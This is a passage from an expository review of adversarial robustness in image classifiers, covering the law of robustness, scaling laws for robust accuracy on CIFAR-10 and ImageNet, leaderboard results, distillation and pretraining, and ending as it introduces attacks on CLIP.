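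$$L \ge \text{const}\cdot\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\log(C(m+1)nd/\epsilon)}},$$

whatever the weights.

The argument works by counting functions instead of weights. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the network's output along a flat surface, where the slope jumps by an amount that depends on the neuron's weights. Two neurons with kinks on the same surface can be merged into one. At almost every point on a remaining surface, only one neuron has a kink, so no other neuron cancels the jump. If the function's slopes all lie between $-L$ and $L$, the jump is at most $2L$. Every smooth two-layer network can therefore be rewritten with weights of limited size, which makes counting possible again.

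The conjecture without the logarithm is still open for most widths, and so is the case of other kinds of neuron, except in very narrow networks. Shmalo's paper is a July 2026 preprint drafted with the help of generative AI tools. The only checks it reports are the author's own review of the proofs and some numerical tests, neither of which is independent, so the result should count as a claim for now.

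In one test, Shmalo trained networks of three widths on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth solutions, and estimated how steep each network became.

| Width | Estimated Lipschitz constant | $\sqrt{n/m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

The bound fell by a factor of four, but the trained networks became only 14% smoother. Extra parameters allow a smoother solution but do not ensure that training finds it. Shmalo adds that the penalty was only a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant and that training did not reach the best solution.

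### A smooth network with nd parameters

The theorem says that a smooth fit needs at least about $nd$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also show that this many are enough, by placing a bump around each training point:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)\,y_i$$

The function $g$ equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly all about 1.4 apart, so a bump around one training point does not reach the others, and $f$ gives every training point its own label. Specifying $f$ requires the $d$ coordinates and the label of each point, or $n(d+1)$ numbers. Li and colleagues used similar detectors to build networks that are robust on their training examples.

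A smaller model can first project the inputs onto fewer dimensions. With 25 dimensions instead of 100, it stores a quarter as many numbers, but the distances between points shrink by about half, so the bumps have to be twice as steep. This matches the lower bound, which also doubles when $p$ falls to a quarter.

The model in this construction is as smooth as the law allows for its size, but it contains only a list of its training examples, with no encoding of the inputs that would help with another task. The law therefore supports the claim that, under its conditions, robust models must be larger, but not the claim that they must contain general representations.

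### Predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real image datasets in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The main difficulty is choosing $d$. Published estimates put the effective dimension of MNIST's digits slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke use a range from 15 to 150, partly because data clustered in a small region behaves, for this purpose, as if it had more dimensions. The law then predicts 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST's 60,000 training digits, compared with 47 million if $d$ counted all 784 pixels.

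Bubeck and Sellke take the observed model size from the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. They conclude that the law is far more accurate than the classical rule, which would predict tens of thousands of parameters.

Whether the observed range matches the law's prediction depends on which end one uses. Three million parameters is well inside the predicted range. But 200,000, where most of the improvement happened, is about three times the number of training digits and a fifth of the law's lowest figure. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so a mismatch of this size is little evidence for or against it.

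ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data's effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than 200,000, and estimate that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained robustly on ImageNet by 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that good robust models might be missing simply because networks are "a couple orders of magnitude" too small.

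Two inputs to this estimate are open to question: ImageNet's effective dimension and the number of pictures. One of the studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite for MNIST estimates ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. At that dimension, the law would require about 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. The estimate also counts the pictures in the full ImageNet collection, but most research on robust training uses the 1,000-class version, which has about 1.3 million training pictures. Using that number alone lowers the prediction about elevenfold. A large shortage of parameters is possible, but that conclusion depends more on the choice of dimension than on the theorem.

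The same arithmetic gives low parameter counts for small datasets. A code-review model trained on 5,000 labelled files, with an effective dimension of 1,000, would need about 5 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has. The dimension is a guess, and code has no natural measure of distance. Still, the law does not imply that a narrow service needs a very large model, because the required size grows with the training set.

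### Models that do not fit the noise

The theorem applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a label error rate of 3.3% for widely used datasets. At that rate, examples whose true label is $+1$ have an average label of $0.967 - 0.033 = 0.934$. A model that always predicts $0.934$ or $-0.934$, matching the sign of the true label, has an average squared error of $1 - 0.934^2$, or about 0.128, which is the noise level. To get a lower error on the training data, a model has to fit some of the wrong labels.

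The law does not apply to a model that stops at 0.128. If the correct labels follow a simple, smooth rule, a small smooth model may be enough. Bubeck and Sellke accept this and note that early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the noise, could avoid the need for a large model. They cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) as confirmation. In those experiments, continued adversarial training improved robustness on the training pictures but worsened it on new ones.

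That supports early stopping, but it doesn't show that wrong labels were the cause. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task, a learner with too few examples is fragile even though every label is correct.

Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting noise more broadly to include the hard part of a task, measured by the error rate of reasonably good ordinary models. On MNIST this would be a couple of percent. But hard examples, unlike random noise, can share patterns that a model can learn without memorising each example. An unusual handwritten 7, for instance, has something in common with other unusual 7s. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version of the law might hold without noise, but say it would have to account for how models learn as well as what they can represent. For the code-review company, cleaning up mislabelled files or stopping training early might be cheaper than buying a larger model.

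### Compressing a large network

Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one does not get around the law, because the theorem covers every function that the small network can compute, no matter how its parameters were found.

Pruning keeps only some of a large network's weights, and the choice of which to keep can itself store information. Bubeck and Sellke show that this helps very little. If someone keeps a million weights out of a billion, choosing each one adds at most about 21 to the logarithm of the number of possible functions, since $\ln 10^9 \approx 21$. Choosing its value from 1,000 options adds about 7. Each surviving weight therefore counts as at most four ordinary ones in the counting argument, which could halve the required Lipschitz constant. Only an exponentially large original network would make a substantial difference.

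Because of the condition about noise, the law does not limit how smooth the small network can be if it copies the large one's sensible answers but not the wrong labels the large one memorised. A successful distillation would therefore not contradict the law.

### Data without isoperimetry

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. If photographs differ mainly along a few directions, a smooth function can vary a great deal from one photograph to the next, and fitting random labels is no longer so unlikely. Wu and colleagues replace isoperimetry with a weaker inequality that holds for any distribution within a ball of radius 1. The dimension drops out, and the bound becomes

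$$L \ge \text{const}\cdot\epsilon\,\sqrt{n/p}.$$

With 10,000 training points and 10,000 parameters, this requires a Lipschitz constant of about 1, while the original law in 100 dimensions requires about 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. They add that researchers have robustly fitted CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, with a million parameters, and ImageNet with 10 to 100 million.

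The weaker lower bound does not prove that smaller models succeed, because it holds for all distributions, including those for which Bubeck and Sellke proved that $nd$ parameters are necessary. The CIFAR-10 figure doesn't distinguish between the two laws, because the original law also predicts a million parameters if the images have an effective dimension of 20. Both laws take the amount of structure in real data as given, so neither explains it.

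Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that no number of parameters can overcome:

$$L \ge \text{const}\cdot\epsilon\, n^{1/d}$$

The dependence on $n^{1/d}$ arises because a ball can hold only so many points that are at least a given distance apart. As more points are added, neighbours with different noisy labels get closer together, and any function that fits both must be steep between them. For 10,000 points, $n^{1/d}$ is 100 in two dimensions but only about 1.1 in 100 dimensions. The effect therefore matters only when the dataset is exponentially large compared with the dimension.

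Wu and colleagues suggest that removing some of the training data may help when the dataset is very large. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which extra images made CIFAR-10 and house-number classifiers more robust. The bound applies only to models that fit the noise in all of their data. A model that stops training before that point can use additional examples to average out the noise.

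### Smoothness and robust accuracy

A small Lipschitz constant is neither necessary nor sufficient for robust accuracy on new inputs. The bump model shows that it is not sufficient, because a new random point on the sphere is about 1.4 away from every training point, so it lies outside all the bumps and gets a score of zero. More generally, a function with $L = 1$ on a 100-dimensional sphere stays within about 0.1 of its average on most inputs, so its values barely distinguish them. Real data may be easier, because if each class forms its own cluster, a smooth function can take a different value on each.

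A small Lipschitz constant is not necessary for robustness either, because the constant measures only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data and still have an exponentially small average slope. A classifier may also be steep only where no inputs occur. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes $L$ ten times larger without changing its answers. For their MNIST comparison, Bubeck and Sellke assume that good robust accuracy implies a small Lipschitz constant, but they call the relationship between the two an open problem.

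von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid the difficulty with scores by measuring distances between inputs. Their classifiers output only $+1$ or $-1$, so the output jumps at the boundary and has no finite Lipschitz constant. They define a classifier's stability $S$ as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. For a finite class of classifiers, with $p$ now standing for the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, they prove that any classifier that fits the training data clearly better than the best member of the class does on new data has

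$$S < \max\left\{\frac{\text{const}}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},\;\; \frac{\text{const}}{\sqrt{d}}\right\},$$

where the second constant also depends weakly on $\epsilon$. The result holds for $p$ of at least $n$. With 10,000 training points in 100 dimensions, stability is then limited to about 0.1 when $p$ is 10,000 and about 1 when it is a million, so high stability again takes a $p$ of about $nd$. The theorem applies directly to networks that store each parameter in a few bits, since there are only finitely many of those. For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar result with a measure based on the gaps between output scores. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable and also more accurate on test pictures.

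An average distance is closer to robust accuracy than a worst-case slope is, but the two can still differ. If half of the inputs are 2 away from the boundary and the other half are practically on it, the average is 1 and an attacker succeeds on half of them. On a 100-dimensional sphere, most points are within about 0.1 of any flat boundary through the centre, and no other way of dividing the sphere into equal halves keeps points much farther from the boundary. Stability can therefore be near 1 only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same answer or if the data form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues say their framework can accommodate such clusters.

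They also suggest that their result may help explain why large language models generalise well, reasoning that such models have enough capacity to fit their training text almost perfectly. But the theorem applies only to models that actually fit their data that closely, and a language model that sees most of its training text only once generally does not.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address the open problem directly. An attacker who can move an input by $\rho$ changes a score by at most $L\rho$, so a smooth model that fits its training data well also has a low squared error on attacked training inputs:

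$$\text{robust training error} \le \big(\sqrt{\text{training error}} + L\rho\big)^2$$

On new inputs, no model can have an average squared error below the noise level. With a noise level of 0.128, a perfect fit, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, robust error is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.128 on new data. A model that memorised its wrong labels will therefore look more robust in training than it is. The attack does not add to this guaranteed gap of 0.118, which would rise to 0.128 if $\rho$ were zero.

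More and colleagues use the gap to derive the same $n^{1/d}$ bound on the Lipschitz constant as Wu and colleagues. When they consider only models with small robust error, the bound also depends on $\rho$. This version is informative only if $n^{-1/d}$ times an unspecified constant is smaller than the amount by which the model fits below the noise. For 60,000 inputs in 15 dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.48, so this bound probably implies nothing about MNIST. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters. More and colleagues write that this would require a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

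## From 2020: how the robustness of image classifiers grows with size, data and compute

The law of robustness sets a minimum size for a smooth model but does not specify its constants. Experiments can measure how much robust accuracy each extra parameter, training image or unit of computation adds. Most of them use CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. On this benchmark, the best accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44%, achieved by Mądry and colleagues, to about 75%.

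Early work focused on size. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, found that ImageNet networks trained against attacks kept gaining robustness as they grew to 638 layers, well past the depth at which ordinary accuracy nearly stops improving. Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, combined a very large network with extra training images and achieved the highest robustness reported on CIFAR-10 at the time.

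### One network, four training sets

An early copy of the *RobustBench* leaderboard lists several networks from that second project. With extra photographs, WideResNet-28-10 scored 62.8%, and WideResNet-70-16, a deeper and wider network with about seven times as many parameters, scored 65.9%. Without the extra photographs, the larger network scored only 57.1%. The photographs therefore improved the score by almost nine points, compared with about three for the sevenfold increase in size.

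In 2021, researchers began replacing the extra photographs with synthetic ones. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, drew millions of pictures from it, and used these for adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues did this in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and Wang and colleagues repeated it with a better generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, reprints their leaderboard scores. All four rows below are for WideResNet-70-16.

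| Year | Training pictures | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 only | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | with synthetic pictures | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | with better synthetic pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 13 points while the network stayed the same size. Training methods also improved over these years, so data may not explain all of the gain.

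Synthetic pictures help, which is surprising because the generator learns from the same 50,000 training pictures as the classifier. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, a generator could not make up for missing examples, because their lower bound covers every procedure that starts from the available examples, including procedures that first generate new ones. The gain on CIFAR-10 has two likely explanations. The generator's design may contain useful prior knowledge about what pictures look like. Or the 50,000 pictures may already hold enough information for a much more robust classifier, and plain adversarial training may extract it poorly.

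### A formula for the loss under attack

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, systematically varied model size and the amount and quality of training data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures, and each network used almost every picture only once. Three generators, some of them stopped early to produce worse pictures, gave seven levels of quality. The researchers measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real pictures. A score of 0 means the statistics match exactly, and the seven levels ranged from 35.5 to 1.65.

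They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test pictures from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training pictures $D$ and the FID. With its quality terms written out, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third stays the same however large either becomes. The fitted constants are

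$$A = 6.69,\quad B = 9.89,\quad E = 0.48,\quad \alpha = 0.24,\quad \beta = 0.23,\quad \epsilon = 0.16,\quad \zeta = -0.28$$

Because $\epsilon$ is positive, worse images raise the part of the loss that remains at any scale. They also shrink the part that more images could remove, because $\zeta$ is negative.

For a network of 267 million parameters, the size of WideResNet-70-16, with 100 million pictures of the best synthetic quality, the three terms are

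$$\frac{6.69}{(2.67\times10^{8})^{0.24}} \approx 0.064, \qquad \frac{9.89\times 2.65^{-0.28}}{(10^{8})^{0.23}} \approx 0.109, \qquad 0.48\times 2.65^{0.16} \approx 0.561$$

They add up to a loss of 0.733. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy falls nearly linearly with loss, as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which gives 70.8% here. That is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, and accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower.

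More than three quarters of the predicted loss comes from the third term, which neither a larger network nor more pictures can reduce. The same calculation gives these predictions for other cases.

| Parameters | Training pictures | Loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| 2.67 billion | 100 million | 0.706 | 72.8% |
| 267 million | 1 billion | 0.689 | 74.1% |
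| unlimited | unlimited | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| unlimited | unlimited, with an FID of 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

Robust accuracy would rise by about two points with ten times as many parameters and by a little over three with ten times as many training images. Better images would raise the maximum robust accuracy by six points. These figures are for WideResNets trained by one method on one dataset, and they would probably differ for other designs.

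### How large a network to train on a given budget

In these experiments, training took about 7,822 arithmetic operations per parameter per picture. A company with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger network and more pictures.

The best way to divide compute between network size and number of pictures depends on the quality of the pictures. With the worst synthetic pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best network size grew with the 0.73 power of compute and the best number of pictures with the 0.27 power. Ten times the compute is then best used on a network 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as many pictures. With pictures from one of the best generators, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43, so ten times the compute is best used on a network 3.6 times larger and 2.7 times as many pictures. Additional poor pictures soon stop helping, so with poor data more of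 the added compute should go into a larger network.

Earlier researchers had devoted too much of their compute to network size. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that 79 million parameters would be the best size for the compute used to set the 2023 record. They trained a network of that size on more pictures than the record holder, and it reached 71.6%. The record holder had over three times as many parameters and reached 70.7%. With equal compute, the formula predicts 71.2% for 79 million parameters and 338 million pictures, and 70.8% for 267 million parameters and 100 million pictures.

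A network half the best size should reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, if it is trained on more pictures. This is usually worthwhile for a narrow service that runs all day, since the company pays for the extra training once and saves money on every input.

More data can make up for a small network only up to a point, and the formula does not capture this limit. It predicts that a network of 6 million parameters could reach about 72% with unlimited pictures of the best synthetic quality. But when Bartoldson and colleagues trained their smallest network on large, high-quality datasets, its loss stayed above the fitted curve. For this reason, they left runs with networks under 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good pictures out of the main fit, although including them changed the constants only slightly. Small networks therefore seem to run out of capacity,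 so the formula is not a reliable guide to how small a robust network can be.

Their own record took more compute. A large network, with 366 million parameters, reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on unaltered pictures. It was trained on 500 million pictures (300 million of them distinct), mostly synthetic imitations of CIFAR-10 with some real CIFAR-10 pictures mixed in. Another network trained on synthetic pictures alone reached 71.7% under AutoAttack. High robust accuracy on this task therefore does not depend on varied training data, though the study did not test whether the networks' representations were useful for other tasks.

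### The predicted ceiling

With perfect synthetic pictures and unlimited scale, the formula's predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues designed a second formula to handle low-quality data better. Its constant is 0.52 instead of 0.48, and converting that loss to accuracy with the same linear fit gives about 87%.

They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. By the first formula, the best use of that budget would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion pictures, with a predicted accuracy of about 89%. The record run used slightly more than $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude and could be far off. Even a budget a thousand times that of the record run would leave the networks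 well below the ceiling, so the practical conclusion depends much less on the exact number.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) came to a similar view in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They fitted scaling laws without a term for data quality and found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

To find out why robust accuracy would stop near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked images and later the originals, and rated their confidence. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

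Some of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Many were merely unclear, but for 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the raters and the network chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looked like a dog.

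This is a problem for the threat model, which assumes that a change of up to 8/255 never alters the right answer. Li and colleagues cited the large distances between image classes, but these evidently do not guarantee that a picture of a horse still looks like a horse after an attack within that limit.

The match between the 90% ceiling and the 90% human score may still be partly a coincidence. People got roughly 89% of the original pictures right, about 25 points better than on the attacked ones. So nearly a third of their errors on the attacked pictures would have happened without any attack, because the pictures are tiny and some are hard to make out. The attack was also aimed at the network, and people might do worse against changes designed to fool them. Three raters from one research team are a small sample, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge.

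Invalid pictures explain only part of the gap between the network and people. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network scored 79.5% and people scored 96.5%, a difference of 17 points on pictures that people can still recognise.

### The best scores now

*VanillaBench* gives the top entry on each *RobustBench* list as of July 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these scores have not been beaten there for about two years.

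| Dataset | Attacker's limit | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The low score on CIFAR-100 fits the evidence about data. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples.

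All four leading entries use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), in which Amini and colleagues modify a network after adversarial training. When one of the network's internal values is close to its average, the method sets it to that average. This removes small changes caused by an attacker before they can add up, much as rounding did in the Bernoulli task. On CIFAR-10, the 366-million-parameter architecture that had held the record at 73.7% gained about 1.6 points from this method, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. By the scaling formula, a gain of that size would otherwise require several times as many parameters.

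*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong result that is not on the leaderboard. Its network, with about a billion parameters and trained on more than a billion images from the web, reached about 71% on ImageNet at 4/255, some 11 points above the previous record. Scale clearly helps on ImageNet too, but the network and the data both changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the network's size. The result also relied on broad data, unlike the CIFAR-10 record.

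### Getting more from a small network

A network can be less robust than its size allows. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports that widening a network without changing the training settings makes it more accurate on unaltered pictures but also makes its answers easier to change by attack, and the second effect can outweigh the first. The paper proposes giving more weight to stability during training as the network gets wider. A network from this project reached 60.7%, third on the leaderboard at the time. An experiment that varies only width may therefore underestimate large networks, because the best settings for a narrow network are not the best for a wide one.

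*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which extra parameters did not always improve robustness. Making the last stage of a network smaller sometimes improved it.

Pruning a large robust network is a more direct test. A pruned WideResNet-28-10 from *HYDRA* (2020) scored 57.1% on the early leaderboard. Carmon and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture and was also trained on extra photographs, scored 59.5%. The loss is small, but the leaderboard doesn't list the share of weights removed, and the two networks may also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a robust network can do without most of its weights.

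*GRAPE* instead grows a small network during adversarial training. The hidden layers of a ResNet-18 start at a quarter of their normal width. At regular intervals, the program widens one of the network's eight blocks by about 15%, so ten such steps would bring a block to full width. The new units initially contribute nothing to the output, so adding them does not disturb what the network has already learned. To choose a block, the program estimates how many independent directions each block's output uses on attacked pictures and divides this number by the block's hidden width. It then widens the block with the highest ratio, which has the least spare capacity.

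Ye and colleagues combined growth with a known stabilising technique, which discourages solutions that stop working when the weights change slightly. They compared the versions on CIFAR-10, with nearly equal computation to classify each image.

| Training | Parameters, relative to ResNet-18 | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 100% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
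| Guided growth | 75% | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Fixed size, stabilised | 100% | 81.7% | 56.1% |
| Growth in a fixed order, stabilised | 100% | 82.5% | 56.5% |
| Guided growth, stabilised | 79% | 82.4% | 56.9% |

The full method beat ordinary adversarial training by 5.2 points with 21% fewer parameters. Stabilising a network of fixed size, without any growth, added 4.4 of those points. Growth added less than one point, which is too small a gain to rely on when it was measured with a single attack weaker than AutoAttack. The saving in parameters is better supported, because the grown networks were at least as robust as full-size ones, both with and without stabilisation.

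The row for the stabilised full-size network is the most useful one for the question of size. This network has the same architecture as the first one but resists the attack on 4.4% more of the pictures, so the ordinary training procedure had failed to find a solution that the network could represent. A researcher who saw only the 51.7% might have concluded that ResNet-18 was too small to do better.

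### Pictures that small networks cannot learn

Better training does not seem to remove the disadvantage of small networks entirely. Lee and Chung found that all robust copies of the small MobileNet-V2 failed on the same 18% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, compared with only 3% for the much larger WRN-34-10, even though the networks had been trained on these pictures with the correct labels. They observed the same trend on CIFAR-100.

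However, the counts for single training methods show that size is not the only cause. Ten copies of WRN-34-10 trained with plain adversarial training all failed on the same 2,608 pictures. With adversarial distillation, the number ranged from 2,579 to 9,682 depending on the teacher. With one teacher, this large network therefore had more unlearned pictures than MobileNet-V2, which had 8,979 across the whole set of methods.

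A high count is not always bad, because a network that skips pictures it cannot handle may do better on new ones. The teacher behind the count of 9,682 also helped small students the most. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. One was uncertain about the pictures that small networks could not learn. The other, one of the 2021 networks trained on synthetic data, was confident about them.

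| Teacher's answers on the hard pictures | Student's robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Fall from the student's best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| Uncertain | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

Students of the confident teacher became more robust early in training but later lost much of the gain. Across a wider collection of public robust networks, teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have less robust students. A teacher's uncertainty about hard images was a much better sign that its students would be robust, and a single ordinary robust network was enough to identify the hard images.

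To check that these pictures caused the damage, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable pictures in their training sets with unlearnable ones. Plain adversarial training and distillation from a confident teacher both gave worse results on new pictures as the share of unlearnable pictures rose. With an uncertain teacher, robust accuracy stayed about the same, and the student never fitted all of its training pictures.

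A company that wants a small robust model may therefore do better to give up on some inputs than to force the model to fit them all. The best student in the comparison of teachers reached 52.7% under AutoAttack, 21 points below the record of Bartoldson and colleagues. Their network was much larger, but it had also learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

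## From 2021: whether broad pretraining makes models robust

The extra data for a robust model can also come from other tasks. In pretraining, a network trains on a large, varied collection before adapting to its own task. If robustness requires general representations, pretraining is the obvious way to get them. Networks that had learned to resist attacks on ImageNet were more accurate on new tasks, but this accuracy was measured on unaltered pictures, so it remained unclear whether the resistance to attack carries over too.

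### Pretraining against an attacker

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested this on the CIFAR datasets. They shrank ImageNet's photographs to CIFAR size and adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on its 1,000 classes. They then adversarially trained the network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five passes through the data, while networks trained from scratch got 100. The attack limit was again 8/255, and the test used 20 steps of PGD.

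| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, after adversarial pretraining | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining added 11.6 and 9.2 points of robust accuracy without making the network larger, and barely changed accuracy on unaltered images. Schmidt and colleagues had suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust training, and these results show that images from other tasks can partly make up for the shortage.

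The gain did not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, in a check with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. The ImageNet representation was also reusable and robust. When they retrained only the last layer on attacked CIFAR pictures and kept the rest of the network fixed, robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than for a whole network trained from scratch.

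Breadth alone did not produce this effect. Hendrycks and colleagues found no substantial robustness when they pretrained on the same images without adversarial attacks, or with attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. Breadth was not necessary either, because Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 73.7% robust accuracy under a stronger test using only CIFAR-10 images and synthetic images modeled on them. The benefit of pretraining may have come mainly from the number of attacked images and less from their variety.

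### Ordinary pretraining on up to 22 billion pictures

ImageNet is small by current standards, so pretraining on much broader data might still help without an attacker. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of ImageNet pictures that a model first classifies correctly but gets wrong after they are altered, and averaged it over six groups of tests. The table shows how far this average fell, in percentage points.

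| Method of fitting | Per tenfold increase in parameters | Per tenfold increase in training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor separately | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| Both factors together | 12.5 | 0.5 |

The figures for data differ because larger models usually train on more images, so a fit that leaves out model size counts some of the effect of size as an effect of data. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted success rate by about 13 points in the separate fit but only 2 points in the joint one.

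The quality of the pictures seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model was DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 142 million carefully selected pictures. Attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time, half the rate that the joint formula predicts. Two models of similar size, trained on about 155 times as many web pictures, were almost as robust. Attacks on SwinV2-L, which has 198 million parameters and learned from 14 million pictures, succeeded 16.8% of the time, while the formula predicts about 30%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that its design and training procedure made up for the small dataset.

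These comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways. Developers of large models may also have used better data and training methods, so the 12.5-point figure does not isolate the effect of size.

The tests are also much weaker than the attacks on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. One group randomly changed hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Two groups laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over the picture, and another manipulated it with objects from a photograph collection. The last two used standard sets of corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones, and of artistic renditions. Many of these changes are easy to see, but none was found by searching for a particular model's weak points. Even a black-box attacker, as Gupta and Passerone (2025) define the term in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, can send a model queries and learn from its answers.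 Zimmerli and colleagues leave attacks that follow a model's gradients to future work, so their results reflect resistance to unfamiliar inputs more than robust accuracy.

Narrow training worked well on one of these tests. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a 26-million-parameter ResNet-50 for three passes through ImageNet, with geometric patterns on half of the pictures. On a related pattern, it came about as close to human accuracy as an 87-million-parameter DINOv2 model, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even when the pattern was faint. The retrained network also handled new shapes and rotations, but not new colours. A small network could therefore match a broadly pretrained one on an alteration its trainers had anticipated, so for a narrow service, broad pretraining may help mainly with alterations that nobody has anticipated.

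### CLIP under direct attack

Attacks on CLIP, a widely used image-text model from OpenAI, show how little protection ordinary pretraining gives against an attacker who knows the model. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture's list points in nearly the same direction as its caption's. To classify a picture $x$, a program writes a caption $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match:

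$$\arg\max_k\; \cos\big(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because CLIP can do it for classes it has never been trained to tell apart.

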